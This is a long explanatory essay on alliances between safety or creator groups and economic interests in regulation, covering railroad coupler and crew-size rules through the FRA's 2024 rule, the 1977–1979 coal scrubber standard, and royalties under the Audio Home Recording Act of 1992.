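American Heritage claims that casualties among trainmen fell 60 percent in the year after the Act. The coupling figures show a smaller drop, 42 percent in deaths and 37 percent in injuries. The Act probably had little to do with this drop, because the deadline was still years away and a depression had cut traffic and put nearly 20,000 trainmen out of work. The longer trend is better evidence of the Act's effect. Between 1893 and 1908 the death rate from coupling fell by 59 percent and the injury rate by 77 percent, despite a bad stretch around 1904. A trade journal of the time suggested that railroads had also become more honest about reporting accidents, in which case the true improvement was larger.

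About a quarter of railroad equipment had automatic couplers by 1893, yet coupling killed trainmen at the same rate as in 1889. Equipping only some cars evidently did little to protect men who had to join whatever cars came into the yard. The railroads made money from the couplers and might have bought them anyway, but the law got all of them to switch.

Safety improved only for the hazards the Act covered. By Aldrich's figures, deaths from coupling fell from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand trainmen between 1889 and 1901, and deaths from falls and overhead obstructions while braking fell from 3.25 to 2.03. Over the same years the death rate from all causes fell only from 8.52 to 7.35, so the other dangers of the job got worse. Aldrich thinks most of the equipment rules the unions won after 1900 achieved little, because they dealt with minor risks. A 1908 law on employers' liability may have done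 more. It raised a railroad's cost for a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000, and the death rate among railroad employees declined steadily after 1910.

### Laws for an extra brakeman

Air brakes left fewer tasks for the brakemen on the roofs, and railroads could run longer trains without hiring more brakemen. In the early 1900s the unions asked state legislatures for full-crew laws, which set a minimum number of workers on a train. A 1907 Arkansas law required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on freight trains of 25 cars or more, except on the shortest railroads. New Jersey required six workers on passenger trains above a certain length.

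Supporters of full-crew laws argued that a small crew could not watch a long train properly. When a train stopped unexpectedly, someone also had to walk back along the track with a flag to warn the next one, which left fewer people to deal with the problem. The laws also meant another job or two on every train they covered. The railroads replied that the money for extra wages would do more good if spent on safety equipment. Governors in New York, Massachusetts and Oklahoma vetoed full-crew bills between 1907 and 1913.

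McChord (1913), in *Work of the Federal Government for the Prevention of Railroad Accidents*, counted 188,037 people killed on American railroads in 24 years. Critics of the full-crew bills complained that legislators who heard such numbers would pass any bill with "safety" in its title. They had a point, because the total does not show how many of those deaths an extra brakeman would have prevented.

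The Supreme Court upheld the Arkansas law in 1911, finding that people could disagree about whether it was necessary but that it was not unreasonable enough to strike down. It upheld the state's crew laws again in 1968, although a trial court had found that they had no substantial effect on safety. By then the laws required firemen on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend. The justices left it to the legislature to decide whether employing them was worth the expense.

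Railroads eventually cut their crews anyway, from about five workers in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The remaining two are an engineer, who drives the train, and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with anything unusual.

### The regulator changes its mind

In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. A few months later an oil train struck a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members kept the fire from spreading. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which now regulates railroad safety, asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety, but the committee's working group could not agree.

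The FRA proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 while admitting that it "cannot provide reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It relied on the two accidents and on six research reports on topics such as fatigue and how engineers and conductors share mental work. None of the reports showed that two-person crews were safer. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the small crew contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster.

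In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the FRA withdrew the proposal because it still had no such data. It called the link between the two accidents and crew size "tangential at best" and suggested that a good emergency plan would have let one person do the same work at Casselton. It also tried to preempt, or override with federal law, state laws that required larger crews. This would have stopped states from requiring a second person themselves.

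The unions sued, and in 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit threw out the FRA's withdrawal, partly because a lack of data could not justify what amounted to a national policy of one-person crews. The Association of American Railroads, the large companies' trade group, complained in FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* that the judges had "rejected robust data", although the FRA had said for three years that no reliable data existed.

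The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then proposed a new rule and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98 percent of them favorable. It issued the final rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), in April 2024. The agency said it had given too little weight to the six research reports in 2019. It also cited trains nearly three miles long, early problems with a new automatic braking system, and a rise of more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human error. None of this evidence compared one-person crews with two-person crews, and the FRA could not put a dollar value on the benefits. Pete Buttigieg, then the transportation secretary, appealed to "common sense" in MHL News' *New DOT Rule on Train Crew Size* (2024).

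In 2016 and 2024, the FRA thought railroads should have to show that a smaller crew was safe. In 2019, with much the same evidence on crew size, it thought supporters of a rule should have to show that a smaller crew was dangerous.

Accident rates for one-person and two-person crews would be hard to compare well. The FRA's accident form recorded how many crew members were on a train but not how many were in the controlling cab, and federal accident investigators asked the agency to fix this in 2016. American one-person crews also work mostly on small railroads, so their record is weak evidence about the safety of a three-mile train on a main line. In 2015 the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, hired by the railroads' association, looked at Europe, where drivers often work alone, and found no evidence that larger crews were safer. But European freight trains are much shorter than American ones.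 Aii's *The Safety Impact of Technology and Crew Size* (2022) faulted the FRA for having no incident data and estimated that technology could address about half of the accidents caused by human error. Even if that estimate is right, it does not show whether a second crew member would have prevented those accidents.

### What the 2024 rule gave the unions

The rule requires two crew members by default. Small and mid-sized railroads that already ran trains with one person may continue if they notify the FRA and meet certain conditions, and they may start new one-person operations that carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads must show the FRA that one person would be at least as safe as two to get approval for one-person crews.

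None of those large railroads was using one-person crews, and Vantuono notes in *FRA Crew Size Rule* that their labor agreements already prevented it. The rule therefore added few jobs, if any, but it gave the unions a second safeguard against smaller crews. Before 2024 a railroad could have offered its workers higher pay to give up the conductor. Now it would also have to persuade the FRA. The Association of American Railroads' *Crew Size* objects that staffing should be decided through collective bargaining, and the Heritage Foundation's *Railroads and Regulation* had dismissed an earlier proposal as a way to protect railroad jobs.

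Railroads and their trade groups challenged the rule in the Eleventh Circuit and lost two to one on August 11, 2026. The majority in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) held that an agency may act on research and testimony without waiting for statistics. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, noting that the FRA had not named a single accident caused by having one person on board instead of two, and that its cost estimate of $6.6 million over ten years left out the wages railroads could have saved. The majority answered that those savings were speculative, since a railroad could still apply for approval. The judges were deciding whether the FRA had acted reasonably, so the ruling is not evidence that the rule prevents accidents.

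The rule remained in force in late 2026. The second Trump administration had defended it in court, and BLET publicly thanked the administration. The alliance is open about its employment motive. In July 2026 the administration proposed stricter English requirements for Mexican crews who bring trains over the border. *Trump administration pushes tougher English rules for Mexican train crews* (Funk, 2026) reports that officials cited both safety and American jobs, and that two major rail unions praised the plan.

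### The emergencies that averages miss

The unions' best argument is that a second person matters most in rare emergencies. These barely affect accident rates, and accident statistics don't count the accidents a crew prevents. A former engineer told the FRA about a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child's attention in time. Other witnesses described conductors who helped a sick colleague or opened a blocked crossing for an ambulance. A firefighters' union worried that an engineer working alone might be unable to tell emergency crews what the train was carrying.

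Averages can miss disasters too. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the country has one catastrophic train accident per decade with two-person crews and would have two with one-person crews. If such accidents happen independently, the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them in a decade when the average is *λ* is

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

With *λ* = 2, the chance of seeing none is about 14 percent and the chance of exactly one is about 27 percent. So even with the risk doubled, there is about a 41 percent chance that the decade will look no worse than normal. The court's majority similarly said that demanding statistical certainty would mean waiting for enough trains to crash.

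This is a good reason not to treat missing data as proof of safety, but the same reasoning would justify a third crew member as easily as a second. One of the trains at Casselton had a crew of three, and a century ago this reasoning supported six workers on a New Jersey passenger train. To set a crew size, somebody has to estimate how often an extra person helps and what else the money could buy. Regulators could learn something by counting near misses and emergencies as well as accidents. The 2024 rule requires annual safety reports from railroads that win special approval, but the reports will be of little use if few railroads apply.

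### Removing a hazard or preserving a job

An automatic coupler protects a brakeman because he no longer has to stand between the cars. A union and a safety reformer both want that, and neither loses anything if the coupler works perfectly. Their interests can differ over a second crew member. The union wants the conductor on the train whether or not he prevents accidents, while the reformer wants him there only until something else can do his work as safely. They may not notice this difference until someone invents a machine that can replace him without making the train less safe.

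Some labor rules both improve safety and create jobs. A 1907 law limited how long railroad employees could work, after the Interstate Commerce Commission had named long hours as a major cause of accidents. The law presumably also forced some railroads to hire more people, but those jobs existed because it had removed a hazard.

The 2024 rule also requires a freight train with a one-person crew to have an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm when the engineer stops responding and then applies the brakes. The FRA could name at least one kind of accident that its rule should make less likely, a runaway train whose only crew member has collapsed, and the alerter guards against that accident without a second crew member.

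The unions got most of the wording they wanted in the rule, and it has so far survived in court. Their members still have their jobs, although contracts already protected those on the largest railroads. The rule's effect on safety is unknown, and the safety reformers lost an outright ban. The FRA's 2022 draft would have prohibited one-person crews on trains carrying certain hazardous materials, the cargo most likely to cause another Lac-Mégantic. Small railroads objected, and the final rule allows those that have run such trains with one-person crews for two years to continue, while others can apply for permission.

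## Coal-plant scrubbers in 1977, where environmental groups allied with coal producers

Unlike DuPont, which could profit from the end of CFCs, coal producers in the eastern United States needed power companies to keep buying their high-sulfur coal. In 1977 they and several environmental groups backed the same change to the Clean Air Act. The change led to a rule, Yandle's prize example, that required new power plants to clean their smoke with scrubbers whatever coal they burned. But the environmental groups had goals of their own, and the alliance broke up before the rule was final.

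### Two ways to meet the 1971 limit

Burning coal turns the sulfur in it into sulfur dioxide (SO₂), which irritates the lungs and forms acid rain and fine particles. In December 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired plants to 1.2 pounds of SO₂ per million British thermal units (MBtu) of heat in the coal.

A power company could meet this limit by burning low-sulfur coal, most of which lay west of the Mississippi. It could also burn high-sulfur coal from Appalachia or the Midwest and install a scrubber. The usual kind of scrubber sprays a mixture of ground limestone and water into the smoke, where the limestone reacts with the gas:

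CaCO₃ + SO₂ → CaSO₃ + CO₂

The calcium sulfite settles out as a sludge, and the plant has to get rid of it.

The EPA had derived its limit by assuming that average eastern coal would emit 4 pounds of SO₂ per MBtu without a scrubber and that scrubbers could remove 70 percent of it, which left (1 − 0.70) × 4 = 1.2 pounds per MBtu. But only three scrubbers were operating at the time, and they often broke down, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Clean Coal/ Dirty Air/ Trading Filth (A)* (2011), a teaching case on the dispute. The EPA accepted low-sulfur coal as an alternative, and many midwestern companies found it cheaper to ship that coal in by rail than to build a scrubber. Each new plant that did so was a lost customer for the eastern mines, which employed more people per ton than western surface mines.

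### How the alliance formed

Environmental groups came to favor scrubbers because they opposed the power companies' alternative. The companies proposed smokestacks up to 1,000 feet high, which would spread the gas over a wider area, and planned to save their cleaner fuel for days when the weather trapped pollution near the ground. The groups sued, arguing that tall stacks only moved the problem to other regions, and increasingly demanded scrubbers as the remedy. American Electric Power, the country's largest privately owned power company, responded with $3.5 million of advertisements attacking scrubbers (*Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers*, 2011). The groups were right that tall stacks moved the pollution elsewhere. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) attributes acid rain largely to the more than 400 tall stacks that power companies built to meet local air standards.

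In the Southwest, plants near Four Corners, where Arizona, New Mexico, Colorado and Utah meet, could satisfy the 1971 limit without scrubbers because the local coal was low in sulfur. A chapter of the Navajo tribe sued to make them install scrubbers anyway and lost. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, won a ruling that the EPA could not let states allow more pollution in regions whose air was cleaner than the national standards required. The ruling threatened to stop industrial growth in much of the West, so Congress had to deal with it. In 1976 House staff who wanted to protect the clean regions took up the Navajo chapter's idea and proposed requiring scrubbers at all new coal plants.

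Until then, eastern coal producers had worked with the power companies to weaken pollution standards. But a power company that had to buy a scrubber would have little reason to pay extra for low-sulfur coal. The producers therefore changed sides and decided to "take up the cudgels for the costliest possible clean-air solution", according to the best-known book on the episode, as quoted in Truth on the Market's *Dirty Coal’s Rent-Seeking Pays Off* (2006). Joseph Brecher, a lawyer for the Sierra Club, complained that cheap western coal was making it hard for eastern high-sulfur coal to find a market, although environmentalists do not usually object when a rule leads industry to buy a cleaner fuel.

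The 1976 bill died when opponents threatened a filibuster. The next year President Carter wanted power companies to burn American coal instead of imported oil, and scrubbers made this plan easier to defend. In July the EPA (1977) called scrubbers the best way to protect public health from the switch to coal. Congress passed the amendments in August.

### A percentage without a number

The amendments required the EPA's standard for new plants to include "a percentage reduction in the emissions" compared with untreated fuel. House staff added this wording in the conference committee. Senate staff, who mostly opposed mandatory scrubbing, added clauses that supported their position. The law did not set the percentage.

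One open aim of the law was to protect high-sulfur coal. The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) lists six purposes of the law that both sides in the lawsuit accepted. One was to force the development of better technology. Two others concerned making new plants burn high-sulfur fuel, leaving low-sulfur fuel for older plants, where emissions were harder to control. Congress also wanted to maximize the use of local fuel.

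In September 1978 the EPA proposed that all new plants remove 85 percent of their SO₂, which analysts treated as an annual average of 90 percent. The agency's own planning office wanted instead to lower the emissions limit from 1.2 to 0.55 pounds and let each plant choose its mix of cleaner coal and scrubbing. Every plant would still have to scrub a little, because no untreated coal could meet the lower limit. The office expected its plan to cost hundreds of millions of dollars less than 90 percent scrubbing and to reduce pollution more in the East.

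Environmental groups considered the lower limit a victory, though they would have liked full scrubbing in the West too, while eastern producers considered it a disaster. A scrubber that removes 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide lets a tenth through, so under a limit of 1.2 pounds per MBtu, a plant can burn coal that would otherwise emit up to 12 pounds. A limit of 0.55 lowers that maximum to 5.5 pounds. Crushing and washing the coal first removes 20 to 40 percent of the sulfur, but the EPA calculated that 12 to 25 percent of the reserves in the eastern Midwest would still need more than 90 percent scrubbing. The producers went back to their old allies, the power companies, which opposed the lower limit because of its cost.

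The EPA received almost 300 written comments after the official deadline in January 1979. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Senate majority leader, held two meetings between EPA officials and the National Coal Association. The Environmental Defense Fund later told the court that this "ex parte blitz" had killed the 0.55 limit. The judges let the rule stand, but their decision does not settle whether the lobbying changed it. In its published explanation, the EPA admitted that stricter limits were technically feasible but kept 1.2 because a lower number would have discouraged power companies from buying high-sulfur coal.

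The final rule came out in June 1979. What a plant had to do depended on how much SO₂ its coal would give off untreated:

| Untreated emissions (pounds per MBtu) | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Remove 70 percent |
| 2 to 6 | Cut emissions to just under 0.6 pounds |
| 6 to 12 | Remove 90 percent |
| Above 12 | Cut emissions to 1.2 pounds |

The lower percentages allowed dry scrubbing, a cheaper process that uses much less water but did not seem able to remove more than about 70 percent of the sulfur dioxide economically. No American power plant was using it yet. Even removing 70 percent required some kind of scrubber, however low in sulfur the coal was.

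### One plant and two coals

A partly invented example shows how the form of the rule affects what a plant buys. Suppose a new midwestern plant needs 30 million MBtu of heat a year. Local coal would cost $45 million a year and give off 6.6 pounds of SO₂ per MBtu. Western coal would cost 20 percent more delivered, or an extra $9 million, but give off 0.8 pounds. *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (Smith and Randle, 1981) reports that price difference as typical and is also the source for the scrubbing costs. Removing a ton of SO₂ cost $333 with the dirtier coal. With the cleaner coal it cost $2,000 by wet scrubbing or $1,504 by dry scrubbing, because the plant had to treat nearly as much smoke to catch far less sulfur.

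Untreated, the local coal would emit 99,000 tons a year (6.6 × 30 million ÷ 2,000) and the western coal 12,000. The 1971 limit would allow a plant burning local coal to emit 18,000 tons, so it would have to remove the other 81,000, which would cost $27.0 million at $333 a ton. The other rows are calculated the same way, with wet scrubbing of western coal under the 90 percent rule and dry scrubbing under the last two.

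| Rule | Coal | SO₂ emitted (tons a year) | Scrubbing ($ million) | Extra fuel cost ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 limit of 1.2 | Local | 18,000 | 27.0 | 0 | 27.0 |
| | Western | 12,000 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 90 percent removal for all coal | Local | 9,900 | 29.7 | 0 | 29.7 |
| | Western | 1,200 | 21.6 | 9.0 | 30.6 |
| 1979 rule | Local | 9,900 | 29.7 | 0 | 29.7 |
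| | Western | 3,600 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 21.6 |
| Limit of 0.55 | Local | 8,250 | 30.2 | 0 | 30.2 |
| | Western | 8,250 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 14.6 |

Under the 1971 limit, the plant buys western coal and emits 12,000 tons. If every plant must remove 90 percent, it switches to local coal and emits 9,900 tons, spending another $20.7 million a year to avoid 2,100 tons of emissions, or nearly $10,000 a ton. Under the final 1979 rule, the plant goes back to western coal, but one farther from the western mines might not. The most a plant would pay in extra fuel costs to get western coal is $27.0 million under the 1971 limit, $24.6 million under a limit of 0.55, $17.0 million under the 1979 rule and $8.1 million under the 90 percent rule. The final rule therefore gave the eastern mines some protection, but less than the 90 percent rule would have.

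These costs are rough. Smith and Randle's figures include a markup for fitting scrubbers to existing plants, and removing only a little sulfur would probably cost more per ton than the figure used in the last row. The example also leaves out washing, which the local coal would need to meet a limit of 0.55.

For a plant in Arizona, western coal is local and the cheapest choice under all four rules. The plant would be allowed to emit 12,000 tons under the 1971 limit but only 3,600 under the 1979 rule, which is roughly what the Navajo chapters and the Sierra Club had been asking for.

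### Ackerman and Hassler's attack

In *Clean coal/dirty air*, the Yale law scholars Ackerman and Hassler (1981) called the result a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers". The book grew out of a 1980 Yale Law Journal article, which argued that the EPA's decision would cost the public tens of billions of dollars and leave some of the most populous areas with worse air than if the agency had done nothing.

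Ackerman and Hassler put much of the blame on Congress. In their account, the scrubber requirement passed largely through committee language that few members examined. Nobody influential had reason to ask whether it served the law's environmental aims, because the power companies were busy fighting protections for clean-air regions and the Carter administration needed support for its energy plan. The EPA's air office thought it would be wrong to deny the coalition what it had won in Congress. Ackerman and Hassler thought the agency should have set a pollution target and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it. They also wanted older plants to burn washed coal, which they thought could cut emissions by one to two million tons by 1985.

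Older plants were central to their argument because the standard applied only to new plants, and raising the cost of a new plant made it more attractive to keep an old one running. Suppose the midwestern plant in the example is meant to replace an old one that emits 4 pounds per MBtu, or 60,000 tons a year. If the 90 percent rule leads the company to delay the replacement by a year, the region gets 48,000 more tons than it would have under the 1971 limit. The new plant then emits 2,100 tons a year less than it would have under that limit, so it needs about 23 years to make up for the delay. Under the 1979 rule, the yearly reduction is 8,400 tons, and making up for the delay takes about six years.

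The EPA partly accepted this reasoning. It defended the lower percentages for cleaner coal in part by arguing that a costlier rule might delay the retirement of "older, poorly controlled plants".

Congress had exempted existing plants because it expected owners to replace or rebuild them before long. Issues in Science and Technology's *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal* explains that the 1977 amendments also required modern controls whenever an owner changed a plant in a way that increased its pollution. Taken literally, this requirement covered so many small changes that it was impractical. In NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, the legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke say that owners used litigation, loopholes and lenient enforcement to keep coal plants open decades longer than legislators had expected, and that the pollution killed hundreds of thousands of people. The 1977 coalition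 isn't responsible for all of this, since the exemption dated from 1970, but it made new plants more expensive and did little about the old ones.

### The reply from the EPA's staff

Lowell Smith of the EPA and Russell Randle, who had recently left the agency, objected that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly attacked the uniform rule proposed in 1978, not the one the agency adopted. According to the EPA's models, the final rule would reduce power plants' SO₂ emissions in 1995 by 14 percent nationally compared with keeping the 1971 limit. Emissions would fall in every region, including by 3 percent in the Midwest, where the 1978 proposal would have raised them. The final rule would require $48 billion in capital spending between 1983 and 2000, compared with $40 billion under the 1971 limit and $82 billion under the proposal.

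This is a good answer to the claim that the 1979 rule would make the air worse, but it depends on dry scrubbers costing less than wet ones. If they cost the same, emissions in the Midwest rose slightly in the same models. Smith had also managed one of the studies that he and Randle relied on. Dry scrubbing became a commercial technology but never displaced wet scrubbing. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, put dry systems at about 11 percent of the world's scrubber capacity and wet systems at 87 percent.

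Smith and Randle were more persuasive about enforcement. Ackerman and Hassler had argued that inspectors could easily check coal by testing samples, whereas scrubbers would overwhelm them. But a company that relies on low-sulfur coal can save money by quietly burning cheaper coal, and EPA officials reported that coal suppliers sometimes made the substitution themselves. A company that has built a scrubber has already paid most of the cost, so it gains less by switching it off. The new rule also required instruments that measured the gas in the smokestack every 15 minutes.

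### What the environmental groups got

The environmental groups had a real interest in western air. The EPA's models projected that if the 1971 limit stayed in force, power plants in the Mountain states would emit 1.23 million tons of SO₂ in 1995, up from 358,000 in 1975. The 1979 rule lowered the projection to 839,000 tons. Ackerman and Hassler thought scrubbers would do little to improve visibility in the West because copper smelters already made the air hazy. Smith and Randle replied that most of the new plants would be in states with few smelters.

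The environmental groups kept fighting after the coal producers had what they wanted. The Sierra Club sued because the rule let plants with low-sulfur coal remove less than 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued over the emissions limit of 1.2 pounds per million Btu. The coal association joined the case to defend that limit against its former allies. Both environmental groups lost. They could have accepted the 1979 rule if they had cared only about having scrubbers installed.

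The environmental groups got a moderate share of what they had demanded in the text of the rule. It required a scrubber at every new plant, but not uniform 90 percent removal or the lower emissions limit they wanted. The coal producers were the organized partner, with a concentrated stake and the support of the Senate majority leader, and the EPA settled the dispute over the limit in their favor. The environmental groups had good lawyers, but to win in court they would have had to show that the EPA had acted unreasonably, which is harder than showing that it could have done better.

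### Cheaper scrubbers, then better ones

Environmental groups also hoped that a strict rule would improve the technology. In 2003, the economist David Popp tested whether it did by linking patents on scrubbers to the performance of individual power plants before and after 1990, when Congress introduced tradable pollution permits. Inventions before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did little to increase the share of SO₂ they removed, while later inventions did increase it.

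Incentives probably explain the difference. An owner who had to remove 90 percent of a plant's sulfur dioxide gained nothing by removing 95 percent, so he wanted to meet the requirement at the lowest cost. With tradable permits, he could sell a permit for each additional ton the scrubber removed.

Other research on scrubbers gives regulation more credit. Taylor and her coauthors examined patents, conference papers and costs, and interviewed experts. They found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated invention more than government research spending did. A companion paper, *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005), also found that new scrubbers became more efficient and cheaper to build as more plants used them. This needn't contradict Popp, since engineers can learn from running scrubbers without patenting anything.

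The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to 16 during the 1970s, mostly before the 1979 rule. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to the strict standards then in force, tight deadlines and a shortage of low-sulfur coal. The 1971 limit therefore helped create a scrubber industry while still letting plants choose their coal. After 1979, demand for scrubbers grew more slowly than people had expected during the debate over the rule.

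### Sulfur trading after 1990

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 dealt with the plants that the 1979 rule had left alone. Congress set out to cut yearly SO₂ emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The program began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest coal-burning units and expanded in 2000 to about 3,200 units, with a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year. The government gave each plant allowances, each covering one ton of emissions. A plant could sell or save any allowances it didn't use, but if it emitted more than its allowances covered, it had to buy more or pay a fine of $2,000 a ton.

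Power companies could once again meet their obligations by buying cleaner coal, and many did. In the first phase, 52 percent of the units mainly switched to low-sulfur coal or blended it in, and they accounted for 59 percent of the reductions. About 10 percent installed scrubbers, which accounted for 28 percent of the reductions. Power plants' SO₂ emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the plants generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. By 2010 emissions were down to 5.1 million tons. Estimated savings compared with more prescriptive rules range from 15 to 90 percent.

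Trading accounted for only part of the drop in emissions. Congress had loosened federal control of rail rates in 1976 and 1980, and the cost of shipping coal from Wyoming and Montana to midwestern plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins report that about a third of the early reductions came from this change, which was not intended to reduce pollution. The benefits also differed from those Congress had in mind. Lakes and forests recovered slowly, while the health benefits of reducing fine particles were worth an estimated $50 billion to more than $100 billion a year, against costs of at most $2 billion.

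Cheap rail freight also reduced the eastern producers' gains. The scrubber rule protected only their sales to new plants, and existing plants were already switching to western coal before emissions trading began. The producers still had enough influence in 1990 to get provisions that encouraged early use of scrubbers, though most of the first plants in the program chose cleaner coal. In 1977 environmental groups had needed allies against the power companies, and the eastern producers were willing to help as long as the rule applied to new plants. The producers would have had good reason to fight a cap on emissions from existing plants, which were among their best customers.

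## Digital recorders in 1992, where musicians allied with record companies

Creators and the companies that sell their work have formed alliances for as long as copyright law has existed. They usually agree that people should pay for copies but disagree about who gets the money, whereas the allies of 1977 fell out over how much sulfur dioxide a power plant could emit.

### What authors kept in 1710

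Until 1695, English law gave control of printing to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers. A member who registered a book could treat it as his property forever. Then Parliament let the licensing law lapse, and rivals began reprinting the guild's books. The booksellers asked for their old powers back and failed, so they began to argue that piracy was ruining authors and their families.

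Parliament passed the first copyright statute, the Statute of Anne, in 1710. It gave the author of a new book the sole right to print it for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive when the first term ended. Those who owned the rights to existing books, mostly booksellers, got 21 years.

Authors could now own a copyright without belonging to the guild, but most sold it for a single payment because the booksellers had the capital and the shops. If the book became popular, the bookseller kept the profits. The second term might have let authors bargain again once a book had sold well, but in 1786 a court held that an author who had sold his whole interest had sold both terms. The booksellers didn't get everything they wanted either, as the House of Lords rejected their claim in 1774 that copyright lasted forever.

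### Perfect copies

Music on cassette sounds worse each time it is copied. Digital audio tape (DAT), which appeared in 1987, stored music as numbers, so the tenth copy in a chain could sound as good as the first. American record companies feared that many people would copy one purchased album instead of buying their own.

It was unclear whether taping music at home was legal. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that people could record television programs to watch later. Electronics makers thought the ruling covered nearly all home taping, while songwriters, music publishers, performers and record companies thought it covered only television.

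The evidence of harm was also disputed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992), the recording industry put its losses at nearly $1 billion a year. A survey for publishers and songwriters estimated 322.5 million lost sales, but it relied on people's guesses about what they would have bought if they couldn't tape. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that four in ten people aged ten or older had taped music in 1988. It also found that people who taped bought more recordings than people who didn't, but it could not determine taping's overall effect on sales.

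CBS Records proposed a system called Copycode, which removed a narrow band of frequencies from the music so that a chip in the recorder could detect the gap and stop recording. Government engineers found that it harmed the sound, sometimes failed to prevent copying and was easy to get around. In July 1989, record companies and electronics makers agreed on a different system that did not alter the sound. Two bills in Congress the next year would have required it in DAT recorders, but neither included any payment for creators.

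### The songwriters block the first deal

Songwriters and publishers opposed the bills because they wanted royalties and because the bills might not cover the digital formats about to replace DAT. In July 1990 they sued Sony, claiming that its recorders encouraged infringement. A song's copyright is separate from the copyright in any recording of it, so they could sue without the record companies' consent.

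The lawsuit gave the electronics makers a strong reason to settle. John Roach, the chairman of Tandy, told senators that stores had not had an exciting new audio technology since the compact disc. In June 1991 the two industries reached a new agreement that included the songwriters and publishers, who dropped their suit.

The songwriters had the same kind of leverage as the parents in the smoke-alarm example had before they lent their name to the bill. Performers had less, since record companies usually owned the copyright in their recordings. It isn't clear how far performers took part in the talks. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed recording artists among the represented groups, but the House Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (1992) does not list them among the negotiators. The agreement still assigned shares to featured performers and to session musicians and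 singers, whose shares were to go through two unions, the American Federation of Musicians and the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists.

The record companies were the organized partner. The country had more than 2,600 of them, but six distributors handled over two-thirds of retail sales. Some record companies also had owners on the other side of the dispute. Hull (2002), in *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*, notes that by 1990 three of the six largest music groups belonged to companies that also made recording equipment. Sony, for example, had bought CBS Records in 1988.

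### What each side got

The Act required digital music recorders to include the new copy control, called the Serial Copy Management System, or an equivalent. On a DAT cassette, it worked through a two-digit code stored apart from the music:

| Code on the tape | Meaning | What happens when someone copies it digitally |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | No copyright claimed | The recorder makes a copy, also marked 00 |
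| 11 | Protected original | The recorder makes a copy, marked 10 |
| 10 | Protected copy | The recorder will not record |

A buyer could therefore make any number of copies from an original but no digital copies of those copies. Analog sources carried no code, so the recorder marked the first digital copy as an original, which allowed one more generation of copies.

Manufacturers and importers had to pay 2 percent of the wholesale price of each digital recorder, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, or $12 for a machine with two recorders. They also had to pay 3 percent on blank digital tapes and discs. In return, nobody could sue them for copyright infringement over the sale of these products, or sue consumers for using them to copy music noncommercially. This protection also covered analog cassette recorders, which carried no royalty and needed no copy control.

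American musicians also wanted the law because it could bring them royalties from abroad. Seventeen countries already had home-taping royalties, and some, including Australia and Finland, would pay Americans only if the United States had a similar system. The accounts of the American funds do not include any money that came from abroad as a result.

Consumers were divided. The National Consumers League supported the bill, while the Los Angeles Times' *A Call to Arms on Record Industry Home Taping ‘Tax’* presented the royalty as a fine on millions of people for copying. Bush (1992) announced his approval of the law on October 28 in *Statement on Signing the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*, saying it protected the rights of songwriters, performers and recording companies to fair rewards.

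### Dividing $100

Section 1006 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* puts two-thirds of the royalties into a fund for recordings and one-third into a fund for songs. From the recordings fund, session musicians get 2⅝ percent and session singers 1⅜ percent. Record companies then get 60 percent of what remains, and featured artists get 40 percent. Publishers and songwriters split the songs fund equally. Before administrative costs, $100 in royalties divides as follows, with rounding:

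| Recipient | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Record companies | 60% of 96% of $66.67 | $38.40 |
| Featured artists | 40% of 96% of $66.67 | $25.60 |
| Session musicians | 2⅝% of $66.67 | $1.75 |
| Session singers | 1⅜% of $66.67 | $0.92 |
| Music publishers | 50% of $33.33 | $16.67 |
| Songwriters | 50% of $33.33 | $16.67 |

Of every $100 in royalties, companies get about $55 and creators about $45. The session players' share is tiny, but it goes to everyone who performed on the recordings, whether or not they belong to the union.

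The record companies had wanted to collect the featured artists' 40 percent themselves and pay it out under their ordinary contracts. A record company typically gives an artist an advance and keeps the artist's earnings until the advance is repaid. Some contracts let the company recover the advance for one album from the earnings of another. Suppose a singer still owed $50,000 on her advance and her share of the home-taping royalties was $1,000. Under the companies' plan, her debt would have fallen to $49,000 and she would have received no cash. The industry estimated that only 15 percent of releases earned back their costs, so many performers would probably have been in her position.

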